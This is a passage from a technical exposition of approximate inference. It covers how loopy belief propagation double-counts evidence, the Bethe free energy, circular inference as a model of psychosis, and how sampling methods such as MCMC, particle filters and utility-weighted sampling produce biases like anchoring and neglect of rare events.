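Linking C to A with another coupling of 1 turns the chain into a triangle. B and C still have no evidence of their own, and the exact probability for A is still 59.9%. But the message that A sends to B now goes on to C and then back to A. Step 2 doesn't stop it, because A sent the message to B but gets it back from C. A second copy travels around the triangle in the opposite direction.

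Let m be the message that A receives from each neighbour once the messages have settled. What leaves A in either direction is 0.2 + m, and it crosses three links before it returns. Each link multiplies the hyperbolic tangent of the message by tanh 1, so m must satisfy

tanh m = (tanh 1)³ × tanh(0.2 + m).

The solution is m = 0.1495. The belief about A is 0.2 + 2m = 0.499, which is a probability of 73.1%. In log-odds, loopy propagation has counted A's evidence about two and a half times. The probability is 67.9% after the first lap, 71.0% after the second and 72.3% after the third. Each lap adds less because the message weakens every time it crosses a link. In a loop of ten such links, the final answer would be about 61%, close to the exact probability.

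*Belief Propagation and Revision in Networks with Loops* (Weiss, 1997) explains the result by unrolling the loop. The messages that reach A after several rounds are the same as those it would receive in a long chain of repeated copies of A, B and C, each with its own copy of the evidence. The chain is a tree, so belief propagation solves it exactly. Loopy propagation therefore gives A the belief that would be correct if each copy of the evidence were an independent observation.

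In a single loop of two-valued variables, the repetition inflates all the evidence to the same extent. Weiss proved that the belief about every variable in the loop is then on the correct side of one half, although its strength is wrong. The speed at which the messages settle reveals how wrong it is. If changes in a message shrink by a factor r on each lap and b is the settled probability, the exact probability is

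p = b − [r / (1 + r)] (2b − 1).

In the triangle r is 0.40, so the formula subtracts 0.286 × 0.461 from 0.731 and recovers 0.599.

Variables attached to the loop but outside it do not have this protection, because the algorithm counts evidence in the loop more often than evidence outside it. Suppose a fourth variable D is connected to A with a coupling of 1 and has a field of −0.18. The exact probability that D is +1 is 48.6%, because D's own evidence slightly outweighs the evidence from A. Loopy propagation gives 52.3%, so an agent betting on D would choose the wrong side even though it had all the evidence needed to choose correctly.

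Repetition can also produce underconfidence. Bolt and van der Gaag (2006) showed in *Decisiveness in Loopy Propagation* that the direction of the error in a simple loop depends on the signs of the influences around it. If one of the three couplings in the triangle is −1 instead of 1, A's evidence comes back with its sign reversed and counts against itself. The exact probability is still 59.9%, but loopy propagation gives only 53.9%. In one of the paper's networks, the exact probability of a variable is about 9% and the loopy estimate is about 17%.

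### Certainty without evidence

With several loops the error can be much worse. Take four variables, link every pair with a coupling of 1, and include no evidence at all. By symmetry, each variable has an exact probability of 50%. Each one now receives three messages and passes on the sum of two of them, so if all the messages are equal, a settled message m satisfies

tanh m = tanh 1 × tanh 2m.

If we write s for tanh m, the identity tanh 2m = 2s / (1 + s²) gives either s = 0 or s² = 2 tanh 1 − 1 = 0.523. In the second case, m is ±0.915. The belief is 3m, which gives a probability of 99.6% or 0.4%.

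The solution with s = 0 is correct but unstable. A very small message grows by a factor of 2 tanh 1, or 1.52, in every round. If one variable has a field of 0.001, its exact probability rises from 50% to 50.05%, while loopy propagation goes to about 99.6%. Messages in the triangle cannot grow this way, because each variable passes on only one neighbour's message at a time and every link weakens it. With four fully connected variables, each passes on two neighbours' messages combined, which outweighs the weakening whenever the coupling is above 0.55.

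The exact distribution here has two peaks, with a 49.5% probability that all four variables are +1 and the same probability that all four are −1. Loopy propagation keeps one peak and drops the other, as the variational fit did with the lost hiker. The resemblance has a mathematical basis. *Generalized Belief Propagation* (Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss, 2000) proved that the algorithm can converge only to a stationary point of the *Bethe free energy*, a quantity from statistical physics that approximates the reverse KL divergence.

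The exact quantity is the *Gibbs free energy* G, which is the ELBO with its sign reversed, so its minimum is minus the logarithm of the normalising sum. Computing G requires the entropy of the belief over all the variables together, and that is a sum over every joint state. The Bethe free energy replaces this entropy with the formula that would be right on a tree:

entropy ≈ Σ H_ij − Σ (d_i − 1) H_i,

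where H_ij is the entropy of the belief about a linked pair, H_i is the entropy of the belief about a single variable, and d_i is the number of its neighbours. In the example with four variables, the Bethe free energy is −5.38 at the correct answer of 50% and −6.01 at each of the two extreme answers. The algorithm therefore prefers the extremes. The true minimum of G is −6.70, lower than −6.01 by 0.69. This is ln 2, the same price that reverse KL charged for dropping one of the hiker's two equal peaks.

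*Understanding the Bethe Approximation* describes a second approximation, in the search itself. The minimisation considers any set of pairwise beliefs that agree on the variables they share, even if no joint distribution could produce them all. For example, three two-valued variables cannot all differ from one another, but the minimisation allows a belief for each pair that its two variables differ.

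Unlike the ELBO, the Bethe free energy gives no general bound on the normalising sum. In a triangle with couplings of 1 and no evidence, the true sum is 1.44 times the Bethe estimate. If one coupling is −1 instead, the true sum is 0.56 times the estimate.

A better search would not have corrected the error in the four-variable example, because the global minimum of the Bethe free energy itself gives the wrong answer. Koehler (2019) proved in *Fast Convergence of Belief Propagation to Global Optima* that belief propagation quickly reaches this minimum from a natural starting point in models where linked variables favour agreement. Mean-field approximation fails in the same way but at weaker coupling, since in this network it stops giving the correct answer of 50% once the coupling exceeds one third.

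### Where loopy propagation works

Pearl warned in 1988 that messages in a network with loops might circulate indefinitely, and that if they settled, the result would not be the posterior. He still recommended the method as an approximation. Interest grew in the 1990s, when engineers found that the decoder for *turbo codes*, which correct errors in transmitted data almost as well as theory allows, was belief propagation on a network with loops.

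Murphy, Weiss and Jordan asked in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference* (1999) whether this success was limited to codes. They compared loopy beliefs with exact probabilities on four networks. Three were a layered pyramid of the kind used in image analysis, a small artificial network of diseases and symptoms, and ALARM, which medical experts built to monitor intensive-care patients. On these three, the messages always settled, after about 9 to 15 rounds on average, and the beliefs correlated closely with the exact probabilities.

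The fourth network, QMR-DT, was a real diagnostic model with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. The team tested it on the four patient cases with known exact answers. In all four, the beliefs about nearly every disease alternated between two quite different values. The exact probability did not always lie between the two, and averaging them gave very poor estimates. Mixing each message with the previous round's message made three of the four cases settle, but some of the resulting beliefs were badly wrong.

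The rarity of the diseases seems to be part of the cause of the oscillation. The prior probability of a disease in QMR-DT is typically about one in a thousand. When Murphy and colleagues replaced these priors with random numbers between 0 and 1, all four cases settled on beliefs close to the exact ones. Low priors also produced oscillation in the small artificial network. The team suspected that the underlying cause was improbable evidence, since a patient with many positive findings is very unlikely when every disease is rare. But when they gave the pyramid network improbable evidence, its beliefs still settled and were accurate, so the oscillation remained only partly explained.

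Murphy and colleagues suggested using convergence to check whether the method suits a problem, because the beliefs were good whenever the messages settled without such help. Oscillation is a useful warning sign, but the example of four fully connected variables shows that its absence proves little. Near the answer of 99.6%, the remaining error in the messages shrinks by more than two thirds each round, so the algorithm settles quickly and appears to work. The theorem that fast convergence means a small error applies to single loops, not to this network.

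The guarantee is firmer for Gaussian variables. *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology* (Weiss and Freeman, 1999) proved that if the messages settle, every mean is exact, however many loops the network has. The variances are generally wrong. Unrolling the network again shows why. The exact means solve a set of linear equations, one for each variable and its neighbours. Every copy in the interior of the unrolled tree has the same neighbours as the original, so repeating the exact means throughout the tree solves the equations there too. The variance, however, depends on how a variable correlates with its own copies. The exact variance is the sum of all these correlations, and loopy propagation keeps only the first term.

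In a model of three Gaussian variables, loopy propagation produces beliefs that are too narrow. The precision matrix has 1 on the diagonal and −0.4 everywhere else, so each pair is positively correlated. The exact variance of each variable is 2.14, while loopy propagation gives 1.67 and a mean-field fit gives 1. Loopy propagation recovers more than half of the variance that mean-field loses because it keeps the links between variables.

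Weiss and Freeman tested the theorem on a grid of 25 by 25 variables in which only a fifth of the points had data. The loopy means were close to the exact ones after five rounds and eventually matched them to the limits of the computer's arithmetic. The variances were slightly too small, with a median error of 0.018 when the true variances averaged 0.322, and the errors were largest where the messages had settled slowest. An agent could safely use such a method if it needed only a best estimate, but it would be overconfident when weighing that estimate against another source or deciding whether to look again, because both also require the variance.

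### Subtracting the echo

Ordinary belief propagation removes one kind of echo, the message that would go straight back along the link it came by. Bouttier and colleagues extend this subtraction to compensate for longer routes. In their *Circular Belief Propagation*, the message from i to j starts from the whole belief B_i and subtracts an adjustable multiple of what j sent:

M_(i→j) = artanh[tanh(β_ij J_ij) × tanh(B_i − α_ij M_(j→i))],

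B_i = κ_i (sum of the messages to i + γ_i h_i).

The parameter α controls how much of the returning message to remove, κ scales down beliefs that loops have amplified, β rescales the links, and γ rescales the evidence. Setting all four to 1 gives the ordinary algorithm. A computer can fit these values on example problems whose exact answers it has calculated.

The team tested the method on random networks of nine variables whose couplings could be positive or negative. Ordinary belief propagation did well when a fifth of the possible links were present. When three tenths or more were present, it performed very badly on at least some networks because the messages failed to settle. The fitted method remained accurate on new evidence at every density, even when every variable was linked to every other. It also beat several related algorithms, though loop-corrected belief propagation, a more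 complex method, was better on all but the densest networks.

The right correction depends on the couplings, so each network needs its own fit, and fitting it this way requires exact answers that are unavailable for large networks. Bouttier and colleagues therefore devised another training rule that needs no exact answers. They feed the network pure noise and adjust α until messages travelling in opposite directions along a link are unrelated, as they should be when the input is noise. The resulting corrections were less accurate than those fitted to exact answers but still good, and the rule worked on a network of 784 variables that restored damaged images of handwritten digits.

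The method also comes with a theorem that some choice of α and κ makes the messages settle on any network of this kind. This does not guarantee accurate beliefs, which depend on how the two parameters are fitted. The proof makes both parameters small, and in the limit every belief shrinks to 50% whatever the evidence. With four fully connected variables and no evidence, setting both below 0.66 restores the correct 50%, but the same setting would also weaken evidence that the agent should use.

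### When a belief shapes what the agent perceives

An agent can also count evidence twice when it arrives over time, even if the problem itself has no loop. Suppose someone watches a sequence of blurred images and has to judge which way they mostly lean. An early impression can make the next image seem to lean the same way. If the viewer counts that appearance as independent evidence, they count part of the early impression twice.

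Lange, Chattoraj and colleagues (2021), in *A confirmation bias in perceptual decision-making due to hierarchical approximate inference*, derived this effect from two standard approximations and tested it on people. In their model, each trial has a category C, either +1 or −1. Every frame f has an orientation x that usually matches C, and the viewer sees only a noisy image e of it. An exact observer keeps a running total of log-odds,

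L_f = L_(f−1) + ℓ_f,

where ℓ_f is the log-likelihood ratio of the new image alone. Every frame then has equal weight.

On this account, the brain also uses its current belief about C to interpret each image, which improves its estimate of x. But the estimate then contains the old belief, so the brain has to divide that belief out before using the estimate to update its belief about C. Both approximations, unlike exact inference, do this incompletely.

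The variational model uses a mean-field approximation, which treats x and C as independent. Let μ_C be the current average belief about C, between −1 and 1, and let μ_z measure how strongly the viewer takes the frame's orientation to match the category. With σ_x² as the variance of orientations within a category and σ_e² as the variance of the image noise, the estimated orientation is

μ_x = (σ_e² μ_C μ_z + σ_x² e) / (σ_e² + σ_x²),

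and the model adds 2 μ_x μ_z / σ_x² to the log-odds of C. Consider an image with e = 0, which favours neither category. An exact observer would add nothing. The model adds

2 σ_e² μ_C μ_z² / [σ_x² (σ_e² + σ_x²)],

which has the same sign as μ_C. An uninformative image therefore strengthens whatever the viewer already believes.

The sampling model represents x by a few random guesses, drawn from the combination of the image and the current expectation. It then gives more weight to the guesses that the expectation had made less likely. With infinitely many guesses, this reweighting would cancel the expectation exactly. With the five used in the main simulations, most guesses fall where the current belief predicted, and reweighting cannot replace the missing ones. Both models gave early frames too much weight, a pattern called a *primacy effect*.

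Suppose instead that the leak runs in the other direction, and an observer adds a tenth of the running total back in with each frame, so that L_f = 1.1 L_(f−1) + ℓ_f. After ten frames, the first has 2.4 times the weight of the last. If the first five frames each favour "left" by 0.5 in log-odds and the last five favour "right" by the same amount, exact inference gives "left" a probability of 50%, but this observer is 87% sure of it. If the same frames came in the opposite order, the observer would be 87% sure of "right".

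The models also predict when the bias should be strong. A belief about the category predicts the next frame well only if frames nearly always match the category. Feedback should therefore be strong when each image is unclear but the sequence is consistent, and weak when each image is clear but the sequence is mixed. Earlier experiments roughly fit this pattern. Studies with faint drifting dots, where the net motion is consistent but hard to see, tended to find primacy. Studies with distinct clicks in the left and right ear tended to find equal weights, or extra weight on late evidence (a *recency effect*). Lange's team had only judged qualitatively where these studies fit, so they tested the prediction directly.

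Twelve observers, including some of the paper's authors, watched sequences of ten 83-millisecond frames. Every frame was visual noise that leaned 45 degrees to the left or right, and the observers reported the predominant direction. In one condition, about nine frames in ten matched the correct answer, and the program made individual frames harder to read until performance fell to about 70% correct. In the other, the frames stayed clear and the program mixed the directions more evenly. Each observer completed at least 1,500 trials per condition. The team then used regression to estimate how much each of the ten frames influenced the observer's choices.

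As predicted, all twelve observers gave more weight to early frames when the images were unclear but consistent with one another. The shift was statistically significant for nine of them individually and for the group as a whole. Because the same people did both tasks at matched difficulty, differences between observers cannot explain the shift.

A rival explanation of primacy is that people stop attending once they have gathered enough evidence, which would also make late frames count for less. The team fitted a model with both a decision bound, at which the observer stops, and a rate at which the running total grows or decays by itself. They then removed each feature in turn and measured how much of the bias disappeared, using an *ablation index* (0 means none of it, 1 means all of it). The index was 0.99 for self-reinforcing integration and 0.18 for the bound, so stopping early played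 only a small part. The two values can add up to more than 1 because the features interact.

This is good evidence that early beliefs amplified themselves in the unclear condition, but less direct evidence of where the amplification comes from. The fitted model describes the growth of a running total, and competition between two groups of neurons inside a decision area could also produce such growth. Lange and colleagues reply that models of such competition depend on the total information in each frame, which was about the same in both conditions, so they would not predict the shift.

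The approximations also explain only half of the observed range. They produce primacy that fades to equal weights, but several observers showed recency in the clear condition. To reproduce that recency, the team added a forgetting term that makes old evidence decay. The size of this term is a free parameter, but it doesn't affect the predicted direction of the shift. The variational model needed a further parameter to weaken its updates, because its bias was otherwise stronger than the observers'.

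In the simulations, forgetting improved accuracy when feedback was strong because it removed some of the evidence that the model had counted twice. A memory that looks defective on its own may therefore compensate for an approximation elsewhere. Lange and colleagues expect the principle to apply beyond vision, wherever an agent interprets current data using a belief that it is also trying to update. A language model that rereads its own earlier conclusions is in a similar position.

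### Circular inference and psychosis

Renaud Jardri and Sophie Denève proposed in 2013 that a failure to subtract returning messages could help explain hallucinations and delusions. Their theory, *circular inference*, treats the brain as a hierarchy that runs belief propagation, with sensory evidence passing up and expectations passing down. Inhibitory neurons would do the subtracting. If inhibition is too weak relative to excitation, α falls below 1 in the notation of Circular Belief Propagation, and some of each message returns to its source, even in a hierarchy with no loops.

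The effect appears even with two variables. Suppose A and B are linked with a coupling of 1 and A has a field of 0.2. Ordinary belief propagation gives A the exact probability of 59.9%, because the graph is a tree. With α at 0, B sends A's own message back to it, and A's probability rises to 71%. *Climbing loops* of this kind amplify sensory evidence and *descending loops* amplify prior expectations, so either can produce strong beliefs from weak grounds.

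The main behavioural support comes from a probabilistic reasoning task. Safavi, Rolland and colleagues (2025) report in *Perceptual multistability* that people with schizophrenia overcounted sensory evidence more than controls did, while both groups overcounted prior beliefs to a similar extent. Milder circularity may also occur in people at risk of psychosis and in the general population. Jardri co-wrote this review, so it is partly an assessment by the theory's proponents.

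Evidence from ambiguous images is mixed. Most people tend to see a Necker cube, a line drawing that can be read in depth in two ways, as if from above. This preference is weaker in people with schizophrenia, who also respond more to cues that favor one interpretation of an ambiguous moving image. Both findings are consistent with climbing loops, but they fit equally well with a simpler theory in which psychosis comes from weak priors and messages don't circulate. However, when each eye sees a different image, perception switches less often in people with schizophrenia, which fits overly strong priors better. Results from other ambiguous displays conflict.

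Safavi and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the variety of conditions grouped under one diagnosis. Circular inference can accommodate both kinds of findings because it has separate loops for evidence and for priors, but this flexibility makes it harder to refute. The overcounting of evidence in the reasoning task is a specific result in its favour. It remains unproven that weakened inhibition causes that overcounting, or that the overcounting causes psychotic symptoms.

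## How sampling misses rare events and leans on its starting point

*Monte Carlo* methods estimate properties of a distribution by drawing random samples from it and counting, as the driver did with random scenarios and flat batteries. Most of these methods would eventually reach the exact posterior, so their typical errors come from stopping early. Mean-field approximation and loopy message passing, by contrast, can stay wrong however long they run.

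### A fair estimate and a lopsided choice

A Monte Carlo program estimates the average of a quantity by drawing N samples and averaging the quantity over them. The estimate is unbiased, and its noise shrinks as N grows, however many unknowns there are. With 100 draws, the driver's estimate would have a standard deviation of 0.047 around the exact answer of two in three.

An unbiased estimate can still lead to biased choices. Suppose an action gains 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 1,000 with probability 0.01. Its expected value is 0.99 − 10, or −9.01, so an agent should refuse it. If the agent instead averages ten sampled outcomes, there is a 0.99^10, or 90%, chance that it sees no loss, values the action at +1 and wrongly accepts. Otherwise it sees at least one loss, and its estimate is −99.1 or lower. These estimates still average −9.01 across repeated sets of ten samples. With 100 samples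 the agent accepts 37% of the time, and it needs 299 to bring that below 5%.

The same agent would usually refuse a good action that loses 1 with probability 0.99 and gains 1,000 with probability 0.01. Small samples therefore make an agent too willing to risk rare disasters and too reluctant to pursue rare windfalls. In many experiments, people who learned about a gamble by trying it a few times also acted as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probabilities warrant.

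Pooling helps if the agents average their estimates, but voting can preserve the error. If a thousand agents drew ten samples each, their average estimate would be close to −9. But about 900 of them would have seen no loss, so a large majority would vote to accept the action.

### When one sample is enough

For many choices, an agent needs far fewer samples to choose well than to estimate a probability accurately. Jacob Bernoulli calculated that it takes over 25,000 draws to have odds of 1,000 to 1 that an estimate is within 0.02 of the true probability. The modern formula gives about 6,800 at most. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) argue in *One and Done?* that an agent rarely needs this precision to choose well.

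An agent must choose between two actions, exactly one of which is right. Let p be the probability that the likelier one is right. The agent draws an odd number of samples and follows the majority. If the majority favours the likelier action with probability q, the agent is right with probability qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). When p is 0.7, exact inference is right 70% of the time, three samples 61% and one sample 58%. If p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, guessing is right 50% of the time, one sample 67%, three samples 70% and exact inference 75%, so the first sample provides two-thirds of the improvement from guessing to exact inference.

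Samples also take time that the agent could spend on further choices. Suppose an action takes as long as ten samples, a right choice earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. In the time one action takes, guessing earns 0.50, one sample per choice earns 0.61 and three samples earn 0.54. If a wrong choice loses 1, a single sample is best until an action takes about nine times as long as a sample. Vul and colleagues think a ratio near ten is reasonable for laboratory tasks, though they call this speculation. They found that small samples are often enough, too, for choices among up to 32 options.

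Some human behaviour looks like the result of one or a few samples. In a study of how people learn categories, the proportion who put each new item in a category closely matched the Bayesian probability that it belonged there. But each person seemed to follow one or a few rules instead of averaging over all the possible ones, and the group used each rule roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei objected in 2008 that a theory with two samples per person is qualitatively different from a Bayesian one. Vul and colleagues replied that a Bayesian agent whose time is valuable should use few samples.

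Their account predicts that people take more samples when more is at stake. They reanalysed 25 studies of *probability matching*, in which people choose an option about as often as it pays off instead of always choosing the better one. When more money depended on the choice, people came closer to always choosing the better option, and the correlation between the stakes and the inferred number of samples was 0.61. They inferred the number of samples from the choices, so the result shows that higher stakes go with more consistent choices, for which extra sampling is only one possible reason.

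The argument also depends on all right choices being equally good and all wrong ones equally bad. Vul and colleagues acknowledge that it fails in Russian roulette, where a few samples can easily miss the fatal outcome. Some engineers still have good reason to make programs act on a single sample. In Thompson sampling, for example, the randomness helps the program explore.

### Chains that start in the wrong place

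Drawing even one sample from the exact posterior can be as hard as computing it. *Markov chain Monte Carlo* (MCMC) builds up samples gradually through a Markov chain, a random sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. van Ravenzwaaij, Cassey and Brown (2016), in *A simple introduction to Markov Chain Monte–Carlo sampling*, describe it as a way to obtain information about distributions, especially posteriors. In its simplest form, the Metropolis algorithm, it works as follows:

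1. Start from any hypothesis.
2. Propose a random change, with each change as likely as its reverse.
3. If the new hypothesis is more probable, accept it. If it is less probable, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the new probability to the old.
4. Repeat, and count the current hypothesis as a sample after every step.

Castillo, Li and Sanborn (2026) point out in *The samplr package* that this takes little computation because the normalising sum cancels in the ratio. In the car example, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.09 for a flat battery and 0.045 for a good one. If the chain always proposes a switch, it always moves from "good" to "flat" but moves back only half the time. In the long run it spends two-thirds of its steps at "flat", which matches the exact posterior probability, without computing the sum of 0.135.

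During an early period called *burn-in*, a chain's samples depend on where it started. In a simple chain whose average position keeps 90% of its distance from the target at each step, 35% of the initial error remains after ten steps and 12% after twenty. The error falls below 1% after 44 steps. A chain like this errs towards its start, so anyone who knows the starting point can predict the direction of the error.

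Successive samples in a chain also resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number of independent samples. If the correlation between neighbouring samples is 0.9 and shrinks by the same factor with each further step, an average estimated from 1,000 steps is about as accurate as one from 53 independent draws. The single sample in *One and Done?* is an independent draw from the exact posterior, so a chain could need many steps to produce it.

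### Anchoring as an interrupted chain

In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a high number gave higher estimates. Tversky and Kahneman explained this effect, called *anchoring*, as adjustment from a starting value that stops too soon. *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring* (Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, 2012) proposes that stopping early may be rational. On this account, a person's estimate moves like a Markov chain, and the person stops during burn-in, while the estimate still depends on the starting value, because further steps would take more time than the added accuracy is worth.

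Suppose the chain that keeps 90% of its distance at each step starts 100 units from the target, and the penalty is 1 per unit of error and 2 per step. Each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance, so another step is worth taking only while more than 20 units remain. The best plan is to take 16 steps and accept a bias of 18.5 units. If time pressure raises the penalty per step to 5, the best plan is to take 7 steps, which leaves a bias of 48 units.

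The model fixes the number of steps in advance to suit typical problems, because tailoring it to each problem would require knowing the distance to the target, and someone who knew that could jump straight there. The bias left after a fixed number of steps grows in proportion to the anchor's distance from the target. For example, after 16 steps, an anchor 200 units away leaves a bias of 37.

In a fuller version of the model, Lieder's group simulated ten published findings about anchoring. They asked separate participants about their beliefs for most of the quantities, then fitted the size of the steps and the penalty for taking them. In one earlier experiment, people had estimated 15 quantities after seeing a low or a high anchor. The gap between the two groups' estimates averaged 48% of the gap between the anchors, and the fitted model gave 53%. The model also predicted fairly well which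 questions would show the most anchoring, with a correlation of 0.62.

The model offers an explanation for why paying people to be accurate reduces anchoring in some experiments but not others. Americans who estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F and adjust downwards, and they adjust further when paid for accuracy. In most experiments where the experimenter supplies the anchor, payment has made little difference, so some psychologists concluded that a different mechanism must be at work. In the model, one mechanism produces both results. People know little about the quantities in experiments with supplied anchors, so their beliefs are nearly flat and the chain accepts steps in the wrong direction almost as often as steps in the right one. The extra steps that payment encourages therefore do little to improve the estimate.

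To test this, the group estimated the number of steps from the questions where people came up with their own anchors, then used it to predict answers to the questions that provided one. The model predicted 44% adjustment from provided anchors with or without payment, consistent with the finding that payment had no effect there. It underestimated the effect of payment on adjustment from people's own anchors, giving an increase of 13 percentage points even after fitting, when the actual increase was 33.

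### Chains that never reach the other peak

MCMC can fail more seriously on a posterior like the lost hiker's, with equal peaks 4 km east and west of the fork. A chain that starts at the eastern peak and proposes moves of 1 km in either direction must cross the fork to reach the western peak. The fork is about 1/1,500 as probable as either peak, so the crossing takes almost 16,000 steps on average, and a run of 1,000 steps has about a 6% chance of completing it. If the peaks were 6 km from the fork, the average would be about 330 million steps.

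Until the chain crosses to the other peak, it moves freely around the eastern one and its averages look stable, so an observer could easily conclude that burn-in was over. The samples resemble a reverse-KL fit that keeps one peak, except that the chain would find the other peak given enough time.

Starting chains in different places, like restarting a variational search, may reveal both peaks but not how probable each one is. A better remedy is to run several chains together, some of them on a flattened version of the distribution where the valley is easier to cross, and let them swap positions. Castillo and colleagues describe a comparison between three algorithms and people who repeatedly reproduced the same length of time. People's errors were correlated over long stretches of trials, and chains that swap positions matched this pattern best.

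### Dominant weights and lost hypotheses

*Importance sampling* draws samples from an easier distribution q, without using a chain, and weights each sample x by p(x)/q(x). Outcomes that q produces too rarely therefore count for more. The method works well when q resembles p, but small mismatches multiply when there are many unknowns.

For example, let p be a Gaussian with 50 independent unknowns, and let q have the right centre but a standard deviation 50% too large for each unknown. With one unknown, 100 weighted samples would be worth about 83 draws from p. With 50 unknowns, the ratio falls to 0.83^50, or about one in 10,000, so 10,000 weighted samples are worth about one draw from p, because a few enormous weights dominate the average.

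A q that is too narrow can be worse because the weights may not reveal the problem. If the rescuer draws positions from N(4, 1), the variational fit to the eastern peak, nearly every draw is east of the fork and has a weight close to one half. Because the weights are almost equal, the sample scores very well on the usual check, even though it misses half of the posterior probability. A draw near the western peak would have a weight of about 40 trillion, but the rescuer will almost certainly never get one.

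A *particle filter* applies importance sampling to evidence that arrives over time. It keeps a fixed number of hypotheses, called particles, and reweights them after each observation. It then resamples them in proportion to their weights, copying likely ones and dropping unlikely ones. This saves computation, but a basic filter cannot recover a hypothesis once its last particle is dropped.

Suppose misleading early evidence reduces the probability of the true hypothesis to 5%. If a particle filter then resamples ten particles, there is a 60% chance that none of them represents that hypothesis. Later evidence that favours the truth by 1,000 to 1 would raise its exact probability to 98%, but a filter that had lost the hypothesis would still give it zero. With 100 particles, the chance of losing it in that one resampling would be 0.6%.

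Resampling can produce certainty without evidence. If a filter starts with ten particles divided equally between two hypotheses, and resamples at random after each of a series of uninformative observations, the numbers drift until one hypothesis has all ten. After fifty rounds, the chance that the filter has become overconfident in this way is over 98%, though which hypothesis survives is random. Engineers reduce the problem by resampling only when the weights become uneven, and by making small random changes to the particles so that lost hypotheses can reappear.

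### Imagining disasters more often than they happen

Importance sampling can also correct the neglect of rare losses. Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, in *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, point out that an agent needs 51 ordinary samples to be 99.99% sure of noticing the fatal outcome in Russian roulette. For a disaster with a probability of one in a million, almost 700,000 samples give only an even chance. They propose *utility-weighted sampling*, which imagines an outcome o with probability

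q(o) ∝ p(o) |u(o) − ū|,

where u(o) is the utility of the outcome and ū is a reference level, such as the average result of similar past decisions. This approximates the q that minimises the variance of the estimated expected utility. The exact formula has the expected utility itself in place of ū, which is what the agent is trying to find out.

In the rare-loss example, with ū set to zero, the gain has a weight of 0.99 × 1 and the loss 0.01 × 1,000, so the agent imagines the loss 91% of the time. With a single sample, it wrongly accepts the action 9% of the time, while an agent with one ordinary sample accepts it 99% of the time. With three samples, the error falls to 2.3%. The correction weights cancel the sizes of the utilities, so the agent only needs to count whether it imagined more gains or losses. This count converges on the right choice because gains outnumber losses in the long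 run exactly when the expected value is positive.

The belief behind the choice can still be badly wrong. With one sample, the agent's average estimate of the action's value is −910, about a hundred times the true loss. Such an agent would correctly refuse the action but might pay far too much for insurance against the loss. Lieder and colleagues justify minimising variance because bias shrinks faster than variance as samples accumulate, but that argument is weak when there are very few samples. With one sample, the mean squared error in this example is about 90 times that of ordinary sampling, even though the choice is much better.

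In a test of whether people over-represent extreme events, 100 people online estimated how many American adults had experienced each of a range of events in 2015 and rated how extreme each event was. The analysis covered 37 events and excluded 22 people who failed attention checks. The more extreme an event seemed, the more people overestimated its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across events. They overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 159 and underestimated that of moving home by 52%.

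Extreme events such as murder are also rare, and people may overestimate rare events for other reasons. Lieder and colleagues cite earlier experiments that provide stronger support, in which people recalled extreme outcomes more often than moderate ones that had occurred equally often. Even so, an agent that samples from memory cannot imagine a disaster that its memory does not contain in any form.

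### Smoothing a small sample

Counting has another weakness when samples are few. Someone who imagines a single throw at a fairground coconut and sees it hit would conclude that hitting is certain. In Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, people avoid this by combining the count with a general prior about probabilities. After N samples, of which S contain the event, the estimate is

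(S + β) / (N + 2β),

as if the person had also seen β occurrences and β non-occurrences. With β = 1 this is Laplace's rule, which gives two-thirds after one hit in one throw.

On average, this pulls every estimate towards one half. With ten samples and β = 1, an event with a true probability of 1% gets an average estimate of 9%. Psychologists call this pattern *conservatism*. Zhu and colleagues regard it as a sensible correction, because the smoothed estimates are more accurate overall if the prior is roughly right. For the 1% event in this example, however, smoothing raises the typical error from 3 to 9 percentage points.

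Smoothing reverses the agent's mistakes on the rare-loss action, making it refuse when it should accept. With β = 1, an agent that saw no loss in ten samples would estimate the probability of a loss at 1/12 and refuse. It would refuse even if the true probability were one in 10,000, when the action is worth taking, and would need about a thousand samples without a loss before it accepted.

Smoothing also makes beliefs incoherent. If the imagined throw hits the coconut and knocks it off, the model assigns a probability of two-thirds to a hit, two-thirds to a hit that knocks it off and one-third to a hit that doesn't. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to one. The model can also produce the *conjunction fallacy*, in which people judge two events occurring together to be more probable than one of them alone. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people draw fewer samples for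 conjunctions because conjunctions are harder to evaluate. Suppose the true probability of A is 10% and that of A and B together is 8%. With β = 1, ten samples for A and five for the pair, the average estimate is 17% for A and 20% for the pair.

### Can these models explain any bias?

Together, these models explain why people neglect rare events and why they exaggerate them. A critic could reasonably object that a modeller who can choose the starting point, the number of samples, the sampling distribution and the prior could fit almost any bias after the fact. The objection also applies to the broader programme that *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) presents, which seeks to understand human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. An analyst specifies the problem, the available mental operations and the computational resources each one uses,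 then derives the best strategy. If that strategy doesn't match people's behaviour, the analyst can revise the assumptions.

The anchoring simulations partly support this objection. Across experiments, the fitted number of steps ranged from 5 to 1,000, and the average step size from 0.01 to 488 units. Lieder's group explain that the data do not determine either number, because many small steps have much the same effect as a few large ones, and that the quantities also differ in scale. But when parameters can vary this much, matching the size of a bias is only weak evidence for the model. In one experiment, the model predicted that incentives would reduce anchoring by 42%, but the observed reduction was 8%.

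A rival account called *probability theory plus noise* can produce the same average estimates for single events as the Bayesian sampler. In this account, people count their samples without smoothing but misread each one with probability d, and the averages match if d = β / (N + 2β). A good fit to those averages therefore can't show that people use a prior. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* uses the Bayesian sampler as a sufficient explanation of its results but doesn't argue that it is a necessary one.

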